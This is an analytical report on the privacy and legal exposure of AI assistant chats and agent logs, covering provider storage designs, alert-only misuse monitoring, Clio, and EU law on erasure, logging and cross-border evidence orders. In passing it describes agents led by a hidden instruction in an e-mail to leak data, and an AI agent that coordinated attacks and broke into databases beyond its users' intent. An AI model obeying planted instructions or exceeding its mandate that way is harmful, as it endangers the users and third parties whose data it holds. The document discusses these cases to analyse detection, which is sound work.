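Intel and AMD respond that they never promised to stop an attacker who can physically handle the machine. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about internet hackers, but less reassuring for a user worried about the provider or a government, because the provider owns the building and a government could send officers into it. These attacks did not target Apple's chips, and Apple says it inspects its servers' components before sealing them. Users of any of these systems still depend partly on someone guarding the data centre.

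### Keys that the user holds

In the fourth design, the user's device creates a key and uses it to encrypt each chat before the provider stores it, so the provider's archive contains only scrambled text. When Nora returns to an old conversation, her phone decrypts it and sends the relevant part to the model. Proton, a Swiss e-mail company, has stored users' chats with its assistant Lumo in a similar way since 2025.

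The key protects old chats but not the one in progress, because the model needs readable text. A provider could protect that chat too by combining this design with confidential computing, which runs the model in protected hardware. The main drawback for users is that they lose their history if they lose the key and have no backup.

OpenAI has announced plans for a similar system for ChatGPT but has not set a date. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reports that Sam Altman told journalists in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about encryption and would probably start with temporary chats. Later that year, while resisting The New York Times's demand for 20 million chats, OpenAI added "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT" to its long-term roadmap. It said this would make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. No release for ordinary ChatGPT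 users is known as of early December 2026.

The same announcement described automated systems that would look for safety problems and send only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers. Human review is hard to reconcile with chats that even OpenAI cannot read. If a reviewer can read a threatening message, some part of the system must be able to release its text. A court could then order OpenAI to use that mechanism for a suspect's chats. OpenAI would have to show that the mechanism worked only for messages the software had flagged.

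Anthropic already lets eligible organisations encrypt some of their data with keys they manage themselves. But Nora's employer would hold the key, so this would protect her work chats from the provider but not from her employer.

### What remains possible under each design

The table describes each design in its plain form, without the additions that some companies have made to restore monitoring.

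| | Zero data retention | Memory on the device | Confidential computing | User-held keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | Provider's software while it answers; staff only in exceptional cases | User; provider too for whatever the device sends | User; software in the protected hardware while it answers | User; provider's software while it answers |
| Blocking in real time | Yes | Yes, if the model runs on a server | Yes, if the classifier runs in the protected hardware | Yes |
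| Linking accounts | From account data and saved scores | From account data and what reaches the server | Very little if a relay hides the user | From account data |
| Searching past use after a new threat appears | No | Only with each user's device | No | Only with each user's key |
| Human review | Only of exceptions, such as flagged images | If the user shares the notes, or of text the provider kept | Only if the user shares the text | Only if the user shares the text |
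| Answering a warrant | Account data, scores and any exceptions | Account data and any text the provider kept | Account data at most | Account data and scrambled text |

All four designs can stop a single dangerous request, but they are much worse at handling threats that develop or are discovered over time. The provider could block the stranger's e-mail if its classifier recognised the hidden instruction at the time. If researchers discovered the trick a month later, the provider could not find the agents that had already followed the instruction.

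These designs should also strengthen users' legal claims to any data that remains. Under *Warshak*, users might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider says it will monitor their messages, whereas a provider with one of these designs says its staff cannot read them. Such a provider would also more easily meet the SCA's "solely" condition.

### Monitoring that releases only an alert

Several companies are trying to restore some of the lost monitoring without letting their staff read anything. In the strictest version, a classifier runs inside the same protected hardware as the model. It reads the conversation and can send out only a short alert, such as "cyberattack, high severity". Users could check through attestation that the software cannot send anything else. A classifier that looks for patterns over several days also needs an encrypted record of earlier sessions that it can decrypt.

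OpenAI and Anthropic now offer businesses systems that release alerts in this way, although they rely mainly on storage that the customer controls. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal. Images that may show child abuse remain an exception.

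*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, describes how OpenAI's system stores data. If a classifier refers an interaction for closer analysis, or a sample includes it, the software encrypts the prompt and answer and stores them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is. If the customer also manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record. OpenAI began offering the system in stages on 22 September.

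Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Customers store prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

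Safety monitoring needs to look at activity over a longer period. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The monitoring is also meant to catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into a database.

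These systems would have helped to different degrees with the attack on Nora's and Tom's agents. The provider's safety check did not flag Tom's session, so OpenAI's system would have saved the session only if some classifier had referred it or the sample had included it. Anthropic's system would have saved it in his employer's storage, but the employer did not ask for the log until 83 days later, so it would have needed to keep the log for much longer than a month.

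An alert without text is also hard to act on. Most flags for rare dangers are false alarms, and a provider normally relies on human reviewers to clear them. If nobody at the provider can read the chats, someone else has to review them. A bank's security team can do this, but Nora has no one, so the provider would have to decide whether to ban her based only on a label and a severity score.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as when a thief uses a company's stolen password, and works badly when the customer is the attacker. If a criminal group set up a company to buy access, it would receive the alerts about its own attacks and would be unlikely to report them honestly. OpenAI would still learn their type and severity and could close the account, but it would have little information to give the police. Both companies reduce this risk by offering the systems only to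 eligible customers.

When the customer holds the records instead of the provider, legal demands go to the customer. A litigant who wants the chats of Nora's employer would ask the employer, which would have to produce relevant records under the ordinary rules of discovery. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), similarly argues that in investigations, zero retention shifts the burden of collecting evidence to the customer. He also argues that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

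Software that can search private records and report matches poses a less obvious danger. The provider could write a new classifier for the stranger's e-mail, run it over every customer's stored traffic, and warn all the victims without reading their mail. But the police could ask a court to make the provider run a different classifier that reports every customer who asked about a certain subject. The provider's inability to read the chats would not prevent this reverse search.

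### Clio and the study of patterns

Another approach looks for trends rather than individuals. Anthropic published the design of Clio, its system for this, in December 2024. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and the model then checks the descriptions for anything private. Analysts see the groups that remain, such as "help with job applications".

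In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio describes common uses, so it does not show how often Clio would find a rare danger. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which it could detect because the accounts wrote similar prompts in large numbers.

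Clio's main privacy rule limits its use for safety. Chats from one person planning an attack would fall into a group too small to appear, or go unnoticed in a large group about crime fiction. Clio also does not protect records from a court, because the provider must still store chats to analyse them. Anthropic excluded zero-retention customers from the analysis.

Later work has questioned how private the results are. *Cliopatra* (2026) attacked a Clio-style system by adding chats written to resemble a target's, so that the target's chat would be grouped with them and influence the group's description. In tests with invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in 39 per cent of cases. *Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, had proposed a stricter method that adds a measured amount of random noise so that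 no one user's chats can change the result by much. The noise makes small groups harder to see, which may be the ones safety staff care about.

### The argument over data out of reach

Privacy advocates prefer technical limits because companies break promises and governments change the rules. The privacy group EPIC was sceptical when Google announced its new storage plan because, in EPIC's view, Google had not kept an earlier promise about location data. If a provider cannot read a record, users do not have to guess how the provider will behave in ten years or who will own the company.

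Many security engineers add that giving safety staff or police special access to a system makes it easier for everyone else to break into. A group of well-known cryptographers made this argument in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by a similar group, applies it to software that scans messages on a user's phone before encryption, and warns that once such software exists, a government can add to the list of things it looks for. The same objection applies to classifiers in protected hardware, although a public log of software versions would let outsiders notice some changes.

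Governments have tried to change such designs before. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and the courts never settled whether the order was lawful. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest form of cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the British government reportedly demanded access. Attestation would make a secret change harder, because phones would refuse to send data to a server running unlisted software, but a government could still order the provider to list the altered software.

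Safety staff reply that some harm can be detected only by reviewing past requests. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Companies seldom choose to upset their largest customers, so adopting the rule is some evidence that Anthropic's staff believed it was essential. But Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers before its replacement was ready, so it must have judged the risk from those customers acceptable for a while.

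Experience so far supports the privacy advocates where the customer is a vetted business with its own security staff, because such a business can keep the records, investigate alerts and answer to a court. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how many attacks its new system catches or misses, so it is too early to say how much the change reduces safety.

The safety case for letting providers read and keep data is stronger for consumer accounts, such as the one Jesse Van Rootselaar used. OpenAI could review her conversations, and later give her second account to the police, only because it could read and keep them. If confidential computing had limited OpenAI to alerts, it might have seen a label for violence and closed the account, with nothing to show the police. Access alone was not enough, though, because OpenAI's staff read the chats and did not report them.

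A provider could let a user's phone release a short passage when a classifier in protected hardware found an immediate threat to life, and keep everything else unreadable to the provider. Publishing the software would let users see what could trigger a release, but it would also let attackers test their wording against it in advance.

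## European Union law: duties to delete, to keep logs and to hand over data

The European Union (EU) regulates how providers handle users' records much more closely than the United States does. EU law limits which records a provider may keep and gives users a right to have them erased. It will also require companies to keep the logs of certain AI systems. Since August 2026, investigators in one member state have been able to demand records directly from a company in another.

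### Why the third-party doctrine has no counterpart

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, whoever holds the data. Under Article 52, governments may interfere with these rights only if a law provides for it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. A European court can start by asking whether the state had good enough reasons and safeguards for taking Nora's words, while an American court first asks whether she kept a reasonable expectation of privacy after giving them to a company.

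In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court left dialled numbers without constitutional protection, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has protected such data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telephone companies store the data about everyone for six months to two years. It treated the storage itself as a serious interference with privacy, even if no officer ever looked at the data. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, it held that a court or independent body must approve police access to traffic and location data. Like the majority in *Chatrie*, it held that protection does not depend on the length of the period the police ask about.

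The Charter mainly binds governments and EU institutions. Companies have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes opinions and inferences, so the note that Nora sees a cardiologist is her personal data even though a model wrote it, and it would be even if the note were wrong.

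### What the GDPR requires of memories and logs

Suppose Nora lives in Lyon instead of Chicago and has the same week. Her contract might well be with an Irish company. OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and it has most of the duties described below. If Nora's employer supplied the account, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider would be its processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions.

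A controller needs one of six legal bases for everything it does with personal data. Nora's contract is the basis for reading her e-mail to answer it. For misuse monitoring, a provider would more naturally rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applies a three-part test: the interest must be real and lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's own interests must not outweigh it. In December 2024 the board gave improving cybersecurity as an example of an interest that could qualify. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* summarises the board's 2026 guidelines on collecting training data from websites, which apply a similar test.

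Software that checks Nora's session for hidden instructions should pass this test. Staff could probably also read the session after Wednesday's flag, as long as they read only what they needed. Letting employees browse unflagged mailboxes would fail because it isn't necessary. The Fourth Amendment, by contrast, does not require a provider to justify a private search.

Reporting a user to the police is harder to justify under the GDPR. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, although a legal obligation could justify doing so. The GDPR's preamble, however, treats reporting possible crimes in individual cases as a legitimate interest. A company can also share data to protect somebody's life.

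Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may supply the legal obligation. Its Article 18 requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it suspects that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime threatening a person's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, but ChatGPT does store what its users write. If ChatGPT is one, OpenAI would have had less freedom to decide whether to report a user like Jesse Van Rootselaar in France than it had in Canada, because Article 18 does not require the danger to be imminent.

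The note about the cardiologist comes under a stricter rule. The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless the person explicitly consents or another listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not on the list. Nora can consent to a note about herself, but not on behalf of a colleague whose e-mail mentions a miscarriage. The same rule applies to a classifier that scores users for self-harm. The European Commission has proposed changes that might allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems, but they were still proposals when Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) discussed them.

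Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a provider may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Text kept only to investigate attacks should therefore not be used for training without a further legal basis. The storage limitation rule lets a provider keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires, but the GDPR sets no number of days. Anthropic's retention periods of two years for flagged text and seven for scores could be lawful in Europe if the company can show why shorter periods would not be enough. That will be difficult to show for a score whose conversation the company deleted five years earlier.

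### Access, erasure and other people's data

Nora can ask for a copy of her data, and the provider normally has a month to answer. Her request covers records that don't appear on any settings page, including the agent log and the classifier's score, as far as they relate to her. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his file. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but usually not their names. Nora could therefore find out whether anyone had opened Wednesday's session.

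She can also have data erased once the provider no longer needs it, or when she withdraws the consent the provider relies on to use it. One request about her heart condition could cover the memory, the original chat and any file, which she would otherwise have to delete separately. The provider may refuse to erase what EU or national law makes it keep, or what it needs for a legal claim. It could therefore keep the log of the leak if it expected a lawsuit, but the expected lawsuit would not justify keeping the note about her cardiologist.

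The colleagues and customers whose messages appear in her log have the same rights, although they never dealt with the provider. The provider should normally tell them that it holds their data. Reed Smith notes that companies collecting training data can skip individual notices if these would take disproportionate effort, but must still publish a general one. An AI provider could make the same argument about people whose data appears in its users' mailboxes. The stranger who sent the malicious e-mail could also ask the provider to erase his address, but it could refuse if it needed the address for a legal claim against him.

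Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published the 71-page guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Iglesias's summary for the law firm A&O Shearman, *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, explains that the controller must design and document the agent's data flows. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) adds that putting an agent into an existing service will often change the processing enough to require a new compliance review. According to Slaughter and May, the French regulator published guidance on agents in the same month that Dutch guidance on generative AI appeared.

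Two Italian decisions against chatbot companies offer less guidance because neither was about agent logs. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over training, transparency, a data breach and safeguards for children, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to iubenda's *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*. In 2025 the same regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a valid legal basis.

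### Logs under the AI Act

The GDPR pushes companies to delete data, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 will make some of them keep it. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use the system), to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

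These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

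A general assistant that answers e-mail and books flights is not on that list, so the AI Act would not require Nora's provider to keep her log even after 2027. If her employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, the system would probably be high-risk. The employer might then take on the provider's duties as well as its own, because the Act treats an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as the provider.

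The AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU law requires it to keep, so each law defers to the other. According to a slide deck from a privacy conference, IAPP's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (2026), the EDPB and the European Commission are working on joint guidelines.

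Until those guidelines appear, the safest course is probably to keep a record of events for six months and delete most of the text sooner. Article 12 requires a system to record relevant events, but not every word it processes. A log could show that the agent opened an application, scored it and sent a rejection, without including the applicant's CV. Investigators would then know what the agent did but might not know why.

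### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category could cover an agent that leaked hundreds of people's e-mails, but California's reporting law probably would not cover such a leak.

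A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines. Companies that signed it promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. They also promise to keep incident documentation for at least five years.

OpenAI could argue that it had no legal duty to report what an internal model did in the break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of what it had promised under the code. That model ran most of the agents, and the Act exempts testing that takes place before a model is released. Without that exemption, the five-day deadline would seem to apply to the break-in.

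Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The amendment postponed duties in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

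For Nora's leak, the GDPR's breach rule matters more. If the sales contract contained personal data, the controller would have to tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It would also have to document the facts of the breach, which would be hard without some of the log.

### Who can order production of evidence

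French investigators who wanted a user's messages from a company in Ireland used to go mainly through the Irish government. Such requests took ten months on average, according to *Ireland’s new law to implement the EU e-Evidence Package comes into force* (Morgan and Guard, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has offered a faster route since 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The Regulation covers every member state except Denmark, regardless of where the data is stored.

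The approval an investigator needs depends on the type of data.

| Data | Who must issue or approve the order | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data, such as name, address and payment details | A judge or a public prosecutor | Any |
| IP addresses, when sought only to identify a user | A judge or a public prosecutor | Any |
| Other traffic data, such as log-in times and the source and destination of a message | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and certain cyber, fraud, child-abuse and terrorism offences |
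| Content | A judge | The same as for other traffic data |

The Regulation defines content as any digital data that is not subscriber or traffic data, so an agent memory, the model's reasoning and probably a classifier's score count as content. An agent log mixes content with traffic data, but this causes less trouble than under the SCA because an order for either type must involve a judge and is limited to the same kinds of crime.

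An order must also be necessary and proportionate, and investigators must be able to get a similar one in a domestic case. The order must concern a specific offence that has already happened, so the police can't use it to look for future offenders. It must name the user or give another unique identifier, unless its only purpose is to identify the user.

That exception might have allowed the first part of the warrant in Maine, which was for the identity of the person who typed the Sherlock Holmes prompt. The Regulation has no rule on whether a provider would have to search everyone's chats to find that person. The investigators would have needed a judge's approval to get the man's other conversations. An order to identify everyone who had asked ChatGPT about a subject would be much harder to describe as identifying one user.

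The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. For content and most traffic data, the investigators must also notify an authority in the provider's state, which can refuse the order on grounds such as legal privilege, press freedom or, exceptionally, a manifest breach of fundamental rights. They can skip the notification if they reasonably believe the crime took place in their own state and the user lives there. In an emergency, the provider hands over the data first, and the notified authority has 96 hours to object.

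A separate preservation order makes the provider save existing data for 60 days, and investigators can extend this by 30 days. The Regulation does not create a general duty to retain or decrypt data, so a French court could not use it to recover a log the provider had already deleted, or to make the provider decrypt one for which only Nora held the key.

Suspects can also ask for an order through their lawyers if national law allows it. Such a rule would have been useful to the Brazilian farmer whose lawyer complained of seeing only one side of a ChatGPT conversation.

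### Whether AI providers are covered

The Regulation covers electronic communications services such as e-mail, online services that let users communicate with each other, and online services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A service does not fall within the second group if its users communicate only with the provider, so investigators cannot rely on that group to obtain a plain chatbot's records.

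But Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* points out that a messaging function counts even if it is a secondary feature. OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, and a court could treat those as communication between users.

The storage test should also cover many AI services. A chatbot provider could argue that storage is incidental, because the chatbot could answer most questions just as well without keeping a history. Nora's agent, however, could not do its job without its memory, files and record of unfinished tasks. The more a provider promotes its assistant's ability to remember users, the harder it will be to deny that storage is a defining part of the service. Storage is least central to a business connection with zero data retention, which would leave little data to hand over anyway.

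No court is known to have decided the point. A provider that guesses wrong could face penalties for failing to comply of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

### The first months

Morrison Foerster's *How to Prepare for an EU Law Enforcement Request* (2026) reported on 25 September that authorities had begun to issue requests under the Regulation. Morgan, Guard and Rexin, in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?*, list Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the states whose authorities can send orders. For now, these authorities can send orders only to an office or representative in a state that has passed the necessary legislation, and not all states have. Ireland has, and Morgan and Guard write that providers based there are expected to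 process more than 300,000 orders a year in total.

That figure is close to the number of requests already being made. Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) counts 303,289 EU requests to eight online companies in 2024, up from 87,015 in 2018. The eight include Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. No order for a user's AI chats has become public.

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), written before the Regulation applied, requires foreign investigators who want data from OpenAI Ireland to go through government channels, except in some cases. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can no longer require this of investigators from other EU states. If the chats were on American servers and the SCA applied, an order could conflict with that Act, which restricts giving content to foreign governments. The Regulation lets a provider object that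 an order conflicts with foreign law, but a court in the state that issued the order can uphold the order.

Critics worry about who will check the orders. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, writes that providers used to assess whether a request was necessary and proportionate, and that the Regulation undermines this practice. Providers can point out a problem with privilege or press freedom, but they have no general power to reject an order as disproportionate. If the user and the crime are both in the issuing state, nobody in the provider's country has to review the order either.

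### Nora's week in Lyon

The table applies these rules to Nora's personal account, assuming that the e-Evidence Regulation covers her provider.

| Record | Must the provider keep it? | Can Nora have it erased? | What would a cross-border order need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note about the cardiologist | No | Yes, by withdrawing her consent | A judge |
| Passport scan | No | Yes, once the booking no longer needs it | A judge |
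| Agent log of an ordinary day | No | Yes, unless the provider still needs it for the service or for security | A judge |
| Agent log of the leak | Only the facts needed to document a data breach | Not while the provider needs it for a legal claim or an investigation | A judge |
| Classifier's score | No | If she objects and the provider has no compelling reason to keep it | Probably a judge |
| Name and billing data | Tax law usually requires invoices | Not until the tax period ends | A judge or a prosecutor |

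### Compared with an American user

Being in Lyon rather than Chicago would help Nora most against the provider. In Chicago, the limits on misuse monitoring come mostly from the provider's own promises, and no federal law gives her a general right to see her agent log or have it deleted. The people she writes to are also better off in Europe. In most of the United States, they would have little claim against a company that holds copies of their e-mails only because Nora uses an agent.

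The e-Evidence Regulation would also better protect the parts of her log that are not content. Authorities need a judge's approval to obtain most of them, and the crime must be fairly serious, whereas the SCA's intermediate court order is available for any crime.

The position is less clear for the text of her chats. An American warrant requires probable cause. The e-Evidence Regulation requires necessity and proportionality, which a judge might apply strictly or loosely, and leaves much of the rest to national law. If the police broke the rules, an American defendant could ask the court to exclude the evidence, although the good-faith exception often defeats such requests. EU law mostly leaves exclusion to the member states, and the Regulation requires trial courts to assess the evidence under national law.

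The e-Evidence Regulation and its safeguards would not apply in a civil suit. OpenAI requires litigants who want a European user's data to serve their papers on its Irish company in a way valid under Irish law. This requirement slows a demand for data but does not prevent it.

American court orders can also affect European users' data, as Judge Wang's preservation order did when it covered their deleted chats. American investigators can use a warrant under the SCA to obtain data that a US company controls abroad. Under the GDPR, such a demand is not a sufficient reason to transfer data unless an international agreement supports it, so the provider may have to break either US or EU law. Nora might not be able to rely on *Chatrie* to challenge such a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's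 property abroad when he had no substantial connection to the United States.
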